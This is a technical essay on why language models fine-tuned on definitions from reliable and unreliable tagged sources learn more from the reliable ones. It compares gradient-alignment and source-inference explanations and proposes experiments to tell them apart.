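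$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

If a prompt contains the examples "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a concept that links names to nationalities becomes more probable, and "Polish" becomes a likely continuation for Marie Curie. Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero and the prediction comes to match the one the right concept gives. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the concepts differ enough. In experiments on synthetic text, in-context learning depended on the documents having this kind of shared structure.

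Reliability could be a hidden variable of the same kind. The two papers explain the control experiment with definitions in the prompt well, but they explain much less of the main experiment, where the variable has to link separate texts and still affect the answer when a question contains no tag. Andreas argues that a model trained on authors who disagree should not be expected to have beliefs of its own, only those of the author it is currently modelling. An inference account therefore has to explain whose beliefs the model expresses when a question names no source.

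An account based on inference about the source also has to explain when the inference happens. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, lists source reliability among the cases in which a model reaches a conclusion without the reasoning appearing in its prompt. This reasoning could happen while the model computes its answer. Evans suggests that in some cases part of it could happen during training, as the model learns a way to compress the data. Versions of latent-source inference differ on this point.

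### Two forms of selective retrieval

Selective retrieval puts the effect at answer time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe it in three steps and assume only that a model stores facts in its parameters in some way:

1. During the first stage, the model stores definitions with the two tags slightly differently, if only because the tags are different strings.
2. It learns to recall the stored definitions when it answers questions. Recalling that xyz is Cleopatra helps with the questions about xyz, while recalling that abc is Socrates does not help with the questions about abc, so the model recalls the reliable definitions more often.
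3. In the second stage, new definitions end up in similar places to the old ones with the same tag, and the model continues to recall the reliable ones more.

But a question about qwe has no tag, so to avoid using its definition, the model would have to determine from the alias alone what kind of definition it had seen. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found no trace of this information in the model's internal activity when definitions had the standard word order, and in the 2024 thread Krasheninnikov called the hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated".

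The refined form avoids the problem by having the model search only where it stores reliable definitions, whatever the alias. The model finds Darwin for bgn, but retrieves random noise for qwe, whose definition is stored elsewhere. It does this without needing any record that qwe's definition was unreliable. The researchers find this plausible, although they do not see why the model's activity would contain no sign that it had retrieved noise.

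In the refined form, reliability in effect now matters at update time. The tag determines where a training step stores a definition, and the model then treats all aliases alike when it answers. This makes the hypothesis very similar to gradient alignment. If questions depend on the parameters where reliable definitions are stored, a step on a reliable definition changes exactly those parameters, so the gradients for the definition and the questions will overlap. The two hypotheses then disagree about how this arrangement arises. Selective retrieval attributes it to the ordinary benefit of recalling useful definitions.

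### Tags that mean "true" or "false"

If the tags come to mean "is" and "is not", reliability could still act at either update time or answer time. To test this interpretation of the tags, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and fine-tuned a model only on new definitions, with the words "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model accepted the "is" definitions more readily on entity attribution questions, but not on questions about attributes such as the country where someone lived. Knowing what the words mean is therefore enough to produce part of the effect. The failure on attribute questions is harder to interpret, because skipping the first stage also left the model with no practice at using definitions to answer them.

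Saying that qwe is not Curie is a stronger claim than saying that the definition is unreliable. The first rules out Curie, whereas a reliability of 1/22 or even 1/1,002 leaves Curie as the best single guess. The model does not seem to have fully learned the stronger meaning, because contradicted definitions still misled it slightly in the first stage. If it had, those definitions would have been harmless or even slightly useful.

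### Sources that resemble each other

The source model estimates each source separately, but real sources have features in common. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, build their account on this. They call anyone or anything that produces text an agent. Agents who tend to be truthful form a cluster, or persona, with common features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. In their generative model, a persona produces agents and each agent produces text:

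$$\theta_{\text{agent}} \sim p(\cdot \mid \lambda_{\text{persona}}), \qquad x \sim p(\cdot \mid \theta_{\text{agent}}),$$

where λ describes the persona, θ describes the agent's beliefs and style, and x is a statement.

No single source is right about everything. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that a model can form a general notion of truth only by connecting sources that are truthful about different subjects, which requires those sources to share features. They propose that the model infers a persona from its input text, represents it internally, and continues the text in keeping with that persona.

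A persona makes a short record much more informative. Suppose half of all sources have reliabilities spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, and the other half between 0 and 0.2, the ranges Joshi and colleagues used in an artificial arithmetic task. After one confirmed statement, the probability that a new source's next statement is true rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, compared with 2/3 under the uniform prior. A model could also trust a source with no record if the source's style resembled that of truthful sources. Random tags have no style, so this should not happen in the tag experiment.

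As stated, the persona hypothesis is about how a trained model answers a prompt. The model infers a persona from the prompt, and probes of a small arithmetic model suggest that it computes both the true and the false answer before selecting one. The hypothesis could also be used to answer Andreas's point about whose beliefs a model expresses. In the tag experiment, the first-stage answers always agree with the reliable tag, so the model could treat their writer and the reliable source as agents with the same beliefs. When asked about bgn, the model would predict this writer's answer, and a statement by the reliable source would be good evidence of what that answer is.

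This removes the need for a notion of truth, because the model only has to learn who agrees with whom. Joshi and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own results. They accept that the features holding a truthful persona together might be superficial, and their evidence is about whether such features exist, not what they are. The extension to the tag experiment has the same weakness as the original form of selective retrieval, because the model would need some way to connect bgn with its source when the tag is absent.

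### Reliability as a hypothesis about the training data

Abduction is reasoning from observations to the hypothesis that best explains them, as when someone sees a wet lawn and infers rain. *Out-of-Context Abduction* applies this to implicit meta-learning, where the hypothesis is that a source is reliable. This hypothesis and the source's statements together imply certain answers to questions, so the hypothesis gains support when those answers appear in training. This reasoning has the same structure as the source model but is not quantitative.

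The paper's own experiments concern chatbots rather than sources. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data had 300 questions and answers about each chatbot but no examples of their behaviour.

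The first experiment tested inference at answer time. The researchers put examples of one chatbot's behaviour in the prompt and asked the model for its name. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no examples and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and examples of Axolotl's behaviour made it less likely to give the name Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three.

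The second experiment is closer to an update-time effect, because it tests whether earlier descriptions make later training more effective. The researchers fine-tuned the models in seven rounds on replies in which a steadily growing proportion of words began with a vowel. They did not mention Axolotl in these rounds. The GPT-4o model that had seen the descriptions reached an average proportion of 0.50 after four rounds, while one that had not seen them needed all seven. GPT-4o mini again showed no significant difference.

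If an inference about identity caused the faster learning, GPT-4o should also have become more inclined to call itself Axolotl. This tendency grew at first, but it peaked after about two rounds and then mostly declined, whereas the sharp gain in behaviour came in the fourth round. From the sixth round, the model called itself Axolotl less often than before the rounds began. The researchers suggest that the model may have been forgetting its earlier training. Even so, the evidence for the faster learning is stronger than the evidence that abduction explains it.

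*Out-of-Context Abduction* proposes two mechanisms. The model might first infer a description of a chatbot's behaviour and then recall the chatbot's name. Alternatively, training on the descriptions might give the name and the behaviour similar internal representations, so that examples of the behaviour activate the name directly. Only the first mechanism would let a model identify which chatbot would not have written a given reply. Both mechanisms are also possible for sources, so a model could associate a tag with correct answers without considering a hypothesis about the tag.

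### Why a model would learn this, and why it would keep using it

All these versions rely on the same argument about training. Many texts in the first stage depend on one hidden fact about each tag, so a model that discovers the fact can predict those texts better. Take the question about regions again, with g = 0.4, and a reader who has not memorised the answers. If the reader treats the tags alike, each definition has an even chance of being true. The correct answer gets a probability of 0.7 when the definition is true and 0.2 when it is false and points to another region. The average loss is

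$$-\tfrac12(\ln 0.7 + \ln 0.2) \approx 0.98.$$

A reader who knows the tags gives the correct answers probabilities of nearly 1 and 0.4, for an average loss of about 0.46, so ordinary training rewards the model for learning which tag to trust. Applying this to bgn and qwe is then a familiar kind of generalisation, from old examples to new ones of the same form.

The calculation leaves out memorisation, which could make the reward much smaller. The model goes through the first-stage data 20 times, and once it has memorised an answer, its prediction no longer depends on the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report that losses on the training questions look the same for the two tags, though losses on held-back questions differ. A model that relied heavily on the reliable definitions should have predicted the training answers about those aliases better. The benefit may have been confined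 to early training, or too small to see in the averages.

The main objection is that the second-stage loss does not reward the model for trusting one tag more than the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this against the idea that tags acquire meanings, but it applies to every explanation of this kind. The usual reply is that all generalisation happens without such a reward. An image classifier, for example, correctly classifies many photographs outside its training set, though no loss rewards it for those answers. The first stage has already taught the model to trust the reliable tag, so the second stage only has to preserve that, and fitting a few hundred definitions creates no pressure to unlearn it.

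This reply is convincing for answer-time effects, because the model has already been trained to answer with the help of reliable definitions. It is less convincing for update-time effects, because the first stage trained the model to give good answers, not to change its parameters in a particular way when trained on a new definition.

Backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, provides a possible link. Consider one layer that multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights W. If δ is the gradient of a definition's loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient with respect to the weights is $\delta a^{\top}$. A training step of size η changes W by $-\eta\,\delta a^{\top}$. When a later question gives the layer the input a′, this step has changed the output by

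$$-\eta\,\delta\,(a \cdot a').$$

The tag comes first in a definition, so it can influence a at every later position. If the first stage has taught the model to process an alias after the reliable tag much as it processes an alias in a question, the inputs a and a′ will be similar, and what the model learns from the definition will carry over to the question. After the unreliable tag, the two inputs will be less similar, and less will carry over. The model's representation of the source therefore affects the update without a separate reward. The result is gradient alignment, but it comes from what the model has learned about the tags and does not require small batches.

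Experiments with the word order of definitions offer some support. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the tag last, after the alias and the name, they could no longer detect implicit meta-learning on entity attribution questions. In that order, the model predicts the name before it reaches the tag, so the tag cannot affect the gradient from predicting the name. A weaker effect remained on ordinary questions, perhaps because the model still had to learn which tag follows each alias and name.

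### Behaving like a Bayesian and representing a posterior

A model can give the answers that follow from Bayes' rule without storing anything like a probability distribution over reliability. The theorem of Xie and colleagues is only about outputs, so it holds for any system that has learned the right probabilities for text, however it computes them. Andreas makes the stronger claim that the model represents the author internally and that this representation causes what the model writes.

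The distinction matters for sources because a much simpler mechanism could imitate the source model. Suppose a model has only one number for each tag, the link from the gradient account. Each confirmed definition strengthens the link slightly, and each contradicted one weakens it. The reliable tag would end up with a stronger link than an unseen tag, and the unreliable tag with a weaker one, which is the same order the Bayesian calculation gives.

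A posterior over a source's reliability includes both an estimate and how certain that estimate is. A source with ten confirmed statements out of 20 and a source with no record both have an expected reliability of 1/2. After ten further confirmations, the first rises to 21/32, or 0.66, and the second to 11/12, or 0.92. A model that represented the posterior would therefore change its estimate much more for the source without a record. If the model instead stored only a link for each tag, with the same value for both sources, it would have no basis for treating the new evidence differently.

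Conversely, a classifier might be able to read a tag's reliability from a model's internal activity even if the model doesn't use it in its answers. This is why Andreas also changed the network's internal state and checked that the text it generated changed too. A comparable test for sources would alter the model's representation of a tag's reliability, either while the model trains on a new definition or when it answers a question about that definition, and measure whether the answer changes.

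## Where the two accounts predict different results

Finding aligned gradients is not evidence for one account over the other, because every account in which the second stage improves the answers predicts aligned gradients. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to change something that would affect the result under only one of the accounts.

### The same numbers under three descriptions

Suppose a model stores everything it learns about an alias in a two-component vector $u$ that starts at zero. A question about the alias has the score $r \cdot u$, where $r = (1, 0)$, and a higher score makes the correct answer more probable. A definition's score also depends on $u$, but only along a direction set by the definition's tag. Training on the definition moves $u$ along that direction, because this raises the definition's score fastest.

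| Tag | Direction | u after a step of 0.1 | Rise in definition score | Rise in question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Unreliable | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0 |

The model learns both definitions equally well, as Pythia did in the tag experiment, but only the one with the reliable tag changes its answer. The cosine between the definition's gradient and the question's is 0.8 for the reliable tag and 0 for the unreliable one. The difference can also be described as one of storage, since most of the reliable definition's content is stored in the component used to answer questions and none of the unreliable definition's is. Someone who favours inference can add that the two definitions' gradients point in different directions because the model has learned which source to trust. All three descriptions fit the table, and measuring the inner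 products more precisely would not favour any of them.

Real models can also store a fact in a place that they don't use when answering some questions. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. They measured the correct answer's rank among the possible answers, where 0 is best. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average rank was 0. When they froze the first 24 layers during fine-tuning, the model still recalled the facts perfectly, but the average rank of the correct language was 6.5. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls facts that a model can recall but not generalise from "inert". It reports that recall predicted generalisation less well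 than whether a simple linear function could read the fact from the model before fine-tuning. In the example, the unreliable definition is inert for questions about the alias.

One kind of answer-time effect can be distinguished from a storage effect at the first step. Suppose a model stores a definition's content c together with a mark m for its source, both starting at zero, and gives a question the score $c(1 + m)$. Each step on a reliable definition raises c and m by 0.1, while each step on an unreliable one raises c by 0.1 and lowers m by 0.1. The question scores are 0.11 and 0.09 after one step, and 2 and 0 after ten. But at the start, the gradient of the score with respect to (c, m) is (1, 0), so its inner product with either step is 0.1. A model that stores all definitions alike and filters them when it answers should therefore show equal alignment for both kinds of definition before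 the second stage, provided it starts with no content for the alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a difference in alignment at this point, which suggests that at least part of the effect arises while the model stores a definition.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

Proponents of gradient alignment could be making either of two claims. The weak claim is that reliable definitions improve the answers more because their gradients are better aligned with those of the questions. For small steps, this follows almost directly from calculus. The strong claim is that the implicit bias of SGD creates this difference in alignment during the first stage.

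Only the strong claim competes with latent-source inference. If ordinary loss minimisation taught the model to process the two tags differently, the weak claim would still be true, but small batches and finite steps would have no special role. Both accounts could also be partly right, with inference setting the direction of the effect and SGD's bias adding to its size. Removing that bias would then shrink the effect but not eliminate it.

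The versions of inference also differ on whether reliability matters when the model stores a statement or when it answers a question. The refined form of selective retrieval involves both, but it makes the same predictions as an answer-time version in tests that change a tag's record after the model has stored the definitions.

The table below gives the predictions, which follow from the accounts and are not experimental findings. "Gap" means the difference in accuracy between new aliases with the reliable tag and those with the unreliable tag.

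| Change to the experiment | Strong claim about SGD | Inference at update time | Inference at answer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first-stage batches, same training loss | Smaller gap | Same gap | Same gap |
| Larger first-stage steps, same training loss | Larger gap | Same gap | Same gap |
| Full-batch first stage | No gap | Same gap | Same gap |
| Full-batch first stage with the penalty added | Gap returns | Same gap | Same gap |
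| Source discredited after the second stage | Earlier statements keep their effect | Earlier statements keep their effect | Earlier statements lose some of it |
| Definitions before any evidence of reliability | No gap | No gap | Gap |
| Unseen tag | Between the other tags | Between the other tags | Between the other tags |
| New cue for a known source | No reason for trust to carry over | Trust carries over | Trust carries over |
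| General reliability signal added during the update | No reason for an effect | New statements gain influence | New statements gain influence |
| Same signal added during the answer | No effect | No effect | Stored statements gain influence |

The batch and step-size tests examine where the alignment comes from. The tests that discredit a source or reverse the order distinguish update-time effects from answer-time effects, so the strong claim and update-time inference predict the same results in those tests. No single row of the table distinguishes all three positions.

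### Changing the strength of the pull

The strong claim makes a quantitative prediction about batch size. Smith and colleagues averaged their modified loss over random divisions of N training texts into batches of B, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{L}] = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{N-B}{N-1}\,\frac{\eta}{4B}\,\Gamma,$$

where Γ is the total variance of the gradients of single texts. As long as the batch is much smaller than the dataset, the pull towards agreement is proportional to η/B.

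With the 16,000 texts in the first stage of the tag experiment, increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 would reduce the coefficient of Γ to 24% of its original value, and also quadrupling the step size would restore it to 95%. The strong claim therefore predicts that the gap shrinks with larger batches and mostly recovers when the step size grows in proportion. In image classifiers, Smith and colleagues found that different batch sizes gave similar test accuracy when the ratio of step size to batch size, η/B, was constant and the batches were not too large. Latent-source inference does not predict that the gap will follow this ratio once the model has learned the tags' records equally well.

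That condition is hard to meet because, with a fixed number of passes through the data, larger batches mean fewer steps, and the model may learn less. An experiment should therefore train each version to the same loss and check its accuracy on the held-back first-stage questions. But it should not equalise the first-stage difference between the tags across versions. If the bias of SGD produces that difference too, equalising it would remove part of the effect under study.

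The change should also be limited to the first stage, where the cause lies according to the strong claim. Every model can then go through the same second stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the batch size in a single round of training, so the change affected both how the model learned the tags' records and how it learned the new definitions.

Smith and colleagues also devised n-step SGD, which weakens the penalty without changing the batch size. It takes n small steps of size η/n on the same batch before moving to the next. To first order, the parameters move as far as they would with one step of size η, and the noise from the choice of batch is the same, but the penalty is proportional to η/n. In one set of image-classification runs, the best accuracy fell from 93.5% with ordinary SGD to 88.8% with n = 16, although the 16-step version made 16 times as many updates.

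The strong claim predicts that the gap shrinks as n increases when the first stage uses n-step SGD. If the gap depended on the amount of noise instead, it would stay about the same, so this test can separate two effects of small batches that ordinary batch-size experiments change together. Running two passes with the batches in opposite orders might also reduce the number of repetitions needed, because it cancels the influence of any particular order in the approximation used by Smith and colleagues.

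All these predictions are for plain SGD. An experiment would first have to reproduce implicit meta-learning without Adafactor, the optimiser used in the original experiments. If the effect were just as strong with an optimiser known not to favour gradient alignment, that would seriously weaken the strong claim, whatever the results of the batch-size tests.

### Full batches with the penalty put back

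Training on the whole first-stage dataset at every step removes the variance penalty. If the gap remains, the strong claim fails for that setting. If the gap disappears, the missing penalty might be responsible, or the model might have failed to learn something else that the gap depends on. Adding the penalty to the loss by hand would help tell these possibilities apart.

The comparison needs at least four versions of the first stage:

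- ordinary SGD with batches of 256
- full-batch training with the same number and size of steps
- the same full-batch training with the small-batch penalty added
- full-batch training with a penalty only on the length of the mean gradient

The fourth version controls for regularisation in general. The strong claim predicts a gap in the first and third versions but not in the second or fourth. Latent-source inference predicts a similar gap in all four, if the model learns which tag is reliable.

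Theory suggests how strong the added penalty should be. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, the best strength for the explicit penalty was 2⁻⁶, the same as the best step size for training without it. Researchers could therefore set the strength from the small-batch run's step size, which leaves them less freedom to adjust it until the gap returns.

The computation required is an obstacle. The original first stage takes about 1,250 steps in 20 passes, but full-batch training takes only one step per pass, so matching the number of steps would require about 1,250 passes, or roughly 60 times as much computation. Krasheninnikov and colleagues needed about six GPU-hours for each complete run with Pythia-2.8B, and Smith and colleagues estimate that an explicit penalty typically makes training take five to ten times as much computation. A model with one billion parameters, the smallest Pythia size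 with a noticeable effect, would be more practical.

Results from other tasks are mixed. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, matched the accuracy of SGD on a standard image dataset by combining full-batch training with explicit regularisation, so the benefits people attribute to small batches don't always require them. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, studied convex problems, whose losses have no separate valleys. They proved that SGD needs on the order of 1/ε² steps to come within ε of the best expected loss, while full-batch descent can need 1/ε⁴, and that regularisation essentially does not change this.

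Neural networks are not convex, and the theorem is about the hardest cases, so it does not predict that the third version would fail to restore the gap. But since a penalty cannot always replace small batches, such a failure would be weak evidence against the strong claim. If the third version did restore the gap, that would show that the penalty is sufficient for the effect. If the gap also disappeared in the second version, the two results together would make a good case that the penalty causes the effect in ordinary training.

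### Discrediting a source afterwards

A person who learns that a newspaper has invented many of its stories will start to doubt stories they read there years ago. Whether a model does the same depends on when a source's apparent reliability affects it. If reliability affects only what it learns at the training step where it sees a story, losing trust in the newspaper later won't change what the model has already learned.

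To test this, an experiment could give two tags, A and B, equally good records in the first stage. In the second stage, the model would learn new definitions from both tags, shuffled together, including one under tag A that links the alias bgn to Darwin. The third stage would contain only questions about half of the new aliases, without tags or definitions. The answers would contradict A's definitions and agree with B's. Afterwards, the researchers would ask the model about the remaining aliases, including bgn.

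A reader who keeps track of sources should now doubt bgn. In the simple Bayesian model, 20 contradictions after 20 confirmed statements lower A's expected reliability from 21/22 to 21/42, or 0.5, and the lower value applies to A's old statements as well as its new ones. An answer-time version of inference therefore predicts a larger drop in accuracy for A's remaining aliases than for B's. Update-time accounts predict no such difference, because the third stage contains nothing about bgn and gives no reason to undo that particular update.

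The design needs source B as a comparison because accuracy for bgn could fall even if the model inferred nothing about A. Further training can make a model forget, and false answers could teach it to rely less on definitions from any source. Only a larger fall for A than for B would be evidence that the model connects old statements with their source. Even that would not show that the model represents trust. It might store definitions from A and B in different places and learn from the third-stage questions to stop retrieving A's, as the refined form of selective retrieval proposes.

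A simpler design would introduce new definitions from A and contradict those, but a sensible reader might then decide that A had become unreliable and keep believing its older statements. A model may have the information to tell older statements from newer ones. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of aliases, one after another. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, including aliases the classifiers had not trained on. After 30 more passes through all the data in mixed order, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

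The third-stage questions in the proposed test avoid this problem because they contradict statements that the model learned at the same time as the one about bgn. Shuffling A and B together also prevents the classifier's signal for age from producing a difference between them.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) suggests that implicit meta-learning may reflect an existing ability of language models to revise their beliefs rationally. Discrediting a source after a model has learned from it would test this more directly than the original experiment did, because doubting the source's old statements requires revising existing beliefs, while learning less from a bad source's new statements does not.

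### Definitions before any evidence

An experiment could also reverse the order of events. The model would first train on all the definitions from both sources, each marked with its source's tag. It would then train on questions about half of the aliases, with answers that confirm one tag's definitions and contradict the other's. The test would use the other half, whose definitions the model stored before any training data showed which source was reliable.

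Update-time inference predicts no gap here, because the model had no estimate of reliability when it stored the definitions. The strong claim also predicts no gap, because definitions and questions never alternate in the training stream, so consecutive SGD steps cannot align them. An answer-time account predicts a gap, since the model could learn from the questions which stored definitions to use.

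In the vector example, such a gap is possible if the tags produce updates in different directions from the beginning, simply because they are different strings. Training on the questions could then turn r towards the direction of the source that turns out to be correct. This would be a learned way of reading the parameters, which would rule out an explanation based only on what happens during the update but would not require the model to estimate anyone's trustworthiness.

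Experiments without source tags suggest that later training can teach this kind of reading. Feng and colleagues paired cities with random animals and invented two relations, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on the "dax" facts first, the "wug" implications first, or both together, and then fine-tuned them all on new "dax" facts. Models that had seen the facts first, or both together, were much better at predicting the new "wug" implications than models that had seen the implications first.

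Feng and colleagues attribute this to what the model has already learned when it is trained on an implication. If it has learned that John Doe is paired with Tokyo, it can learn to use that fact to predict the tiger. Otherwise it can only memorise "tiger" as the answer. The reversed test relies on the same process, because its questions come after the definitions. However, models trained on the implications first still generalised a little, which the proposed mechanism does not explain.

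An experiment could also find no gap simply because the model cannot answer questions about facts it has memorised. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model memorised invented biographies with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, its accuracy on questions about the others was still close to zero. Accuracy improved when the biographies were more varied. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation in a very simple model. Fine-tuning has to cover enough of the relations and wordings through which the model first learned the facts, though it does not have to revisit every fact.

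The reversed test should therefore include questions of every type and definitions that vary in wording. Before comparing the tags, researchers would need to check that untested aliases with definitions do better than aliases without definitions. They should also compare the two tags within one run, because a comparison with the usual order would mix the effect of reliability with the effect of the definitions' age.

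A brief search found no published result for this test or for discrediting a source after the second stage. The closest experiment with sources is in *Taken out of context* (2023), which varied the reliability of two invented news outlets. It put the outlets' statements and the evidence about them in the same fine-tuning set, so it cannot show whether their order matters.

### Unseen tags and new cues

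An unseen tag is of limited use for separating the two accounts, because both can predict that its effect will fall between those of the reliable and unreliable tags. Both therefore have difficulty explaining why models scored higher with the unseen tag than with the reliable one on entity attribution questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the reliable tag was ahead when they trained on all the data in a single round, so the anomaly may depend on training in separate stages.

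A more informative experiment would change how common reliable sources are. Suppose that 18 of the 20 tags in the first stage are always right and the other two are always wrong. If a reader knows that sources are of these two kinds and initially considers every proportion equally likely, the probability that a new source is reliable is 19/22, or 0.86. With two reliable tags and 18 unreliable ones, it is 3/22, or 0.14. A model with a separate link for each tag would treat the unseen tag the same way in both cases. But a link shared by all definitions would also become stronger when most definitions are right, so the experiment would be a better test of whether learning generalises across sources than of how it does so.

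A test that uses new tags for known sources would separate the two accounts more clearly. After the first stage, the model would learn from sentences such as "zxcvbn is another name for qwerty" that an unfamiliar tag refers to the same source as the reliable tag. It would learn in the same way that a second unfamiliar tag refers to the unreliable source. These sentences would contain no aliases, people or answers. The model would then train on new definitions that carry only the unfamiliar tags.

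If the model treats reliability as a property of the source, it should learn more from definitions with the reliable source's new name. The strong claim gives no reason to expect this, because neither new name has appeared near a question whose gradient SGD could have aligned with it. A defender of the strong claim could reply that the identity sentences make a source's old and new names similar inside the model, so the link established for the old name carries over to the new one. This reply is reasonable, but it would explain the result mostly by what the model has learned about the names.

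Failure to transfer would be harder to interpret, because language models trained on "A is B" often do not learn "B is A". Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found little sign of implicit meta-learning when the person's name came before the alias in a definition. The identity sentences should therefore appear in both directions, and a check before the test should confirm that the model can match each new name to its source. The source should also have a track record in the training data. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that making documents look more or less credible had little effect on learning, but a credible appearance is a different kind of cue from a second name for a source with a known track record.

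### Intervening inside the model

Researchers could also alter the model's representation of a tag directly. They would record the model's internal activity on several reliable and several unreliable tags, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction that might represent reliability in general. Researchers would add it to the activity at a different tag while the model trains on new definitions, remove it after training, and ask the usual questions.

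The direction needs to come from other tags, because simply making the model process the unreliable tag exactly as it processes the reliable one would change the gradients accordingly, and the new definitions should then gain influence under any account. A direction taken from other sources would work only if the model represents their reliability in a shared way. Latent-source inference predicts such a shared representation. The strong claim doesn't predict it, but could accommodate the result if SGD had produced a single adjustment for many tags.

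The same direction can be added while the model answers a question about qwe. The question has no tag, so the direction would have to be added at the alias. If the model then names Curie more often, it must have stored the definition and left it partly unused. Testing aliases without definitions would show whether the change merely makes the model more likely to guess a name. Update-time accounts predict no specific effect, because they hold that a source's reliability affects the model only during training.

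Moving weight changes between models would be another way to separate writing from reading. Feng and colleagues took the weight change that training on implications had made in one model and added it to a second model, which had learned different facts. The average rank of the implications that followed from the second model's facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. A control change, from training on the implications without the facts, improved it only to 8.38. The added weights therefore gave the second model a way of using facts, and not just more facts.

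To test this for sources, researchers could first train two copies of a model so that tag A is reliable for the first copy and tag B for the second. They would then train both copies on the same new definitions, and add the first copy's weight change from this second stage to the second copy's weights from before that stage. If reliability affects what the model stores in its weights, the combined model should do better on definitions with tag A. It should do better on those with tag B if reliability affects what the model retrieves. The refined form of selective retrieval predicts the advantage for B, because the second copy would retrieve from where B's definitions are stored.

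This works only if a weight change from one copy also works in the other. Transfers between copies that have the same records but were trained on differently shuffled data would show how much is lost. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) describes a more local version in which a model uses its fine-tuned weights only while it processes certain tokens. Using them for the first name in a sentence and for the last token before the answer recovered nearly the full benefit of fine-tuning. With bgn and qwe, using the second-stage weights only at the alias would test whether the tags change what the model stores about the alias. Using them only at the last token would test whether the tags change what the model retrieves just before it answers.

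## Gradient measurements and batch-size experiments

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the gradient account directly. They measured how well the gradients of definitions align with those of questions after the first stage, to test the weak claim that reliable definitions help more because they are better aligned. They also repeated the experiment with different batch sizes to test the strong claim that the implicit bias of SGD creates this difference.

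### Alignment before the second stage

The researchers computed the gradients after the model had finished the first stage and before it trained on any text about bgn or qwe. For each new definition, they took the gradient of its loss and the gradient for each question about the same alias, with the answer that fits the definition. They then averaged a measure of similarity, ρ, over these pairs:

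$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j}\rho(d_i,\ q_{ij}).$$

Here n is the number of definitions with a given tag, k is the number of questions about each alias, $d_i$ is the gradient for definition i, and $q_{ij}$ is the gradient for question j about its alias. Each gradient is a single vector covering all the model's parameters, averaged over the tokens of the text. With 320 aliases and six questions about each, the average covers 1,920 definition-question pairs per tag.

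They used the inner product and the cosine, which rise as alignment improves, and the squared distance between the two gradients, which falls. They made the same measurements for the aliases the model had trained on in the first stage.

| Measure | New definitions, 10 runs | First-stage definitions, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | Higher for the reliable tag | Higher for the reliable tag |
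| Cosine | Higher for the reliable tag | Higher for the reliable tag |
| Squared distance | No difference, or larger for the reliable tag | Smaller for the reliable tag |

The results for new definitions matter most. The tags change with each run, so the difference between them must have developed during the first stage. It is also present before the first step of the second stage, as the weak claim requires. But the paper graphs the results without stating the values, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. It would help to know whether the inner products, multiplied by the step size, predict how much the answers improve after one step.

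The results for first-stage definitions agree on all three measures, but they are weaker evidence because the training answers about abc contradict its definition. Any model that connects the two should therefore show poor alignment between them. With the new aliases, every answer fits the alias's definition, and only the tag differs.

### Why the length of the gradients matters

Like the gradient variance in SGD's penalty, the squared distance depends on the length of the gradients as well as on the angle between them, so two long gradients can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. The following invented numbers reproduce the pattern that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found:

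| Tag | Length of each gradient | Cosine | Inner product | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Unreliable | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 4.05 |

The reliable tag's gradients are better aligned here by both cosine and inner product, but the squared distance between them is larger. The researchers attribute this to gradient length, since the reliable tag's gradients appeared longer.

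Longer gradients can also raise the inner product when the angle stays the same. In the example, the lengths alone would make the reliable tag's inner product 1.8 times as large. Researchers who trace a model's behaviour back to its training data have the same problem. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) scales all gradients to length one, because otherwise a few training texts with very large gradients appear to influence many unrelated answers. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how models learn grammar, divides by the length of the training gradient for a similar reason. Length cannot explain the higher cosine in the tag experiment, because cosine depends only on the angle between the gradients.

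Gradient length still affects learning. In a batch that mixes both tags, a definition with a longer gradient contributes more to the shared step, even if an optimiser such as Adafactor rescales that step afterwards. Reliable definitions may therefore benefit from both a better gradient direction and a larger share of each update.

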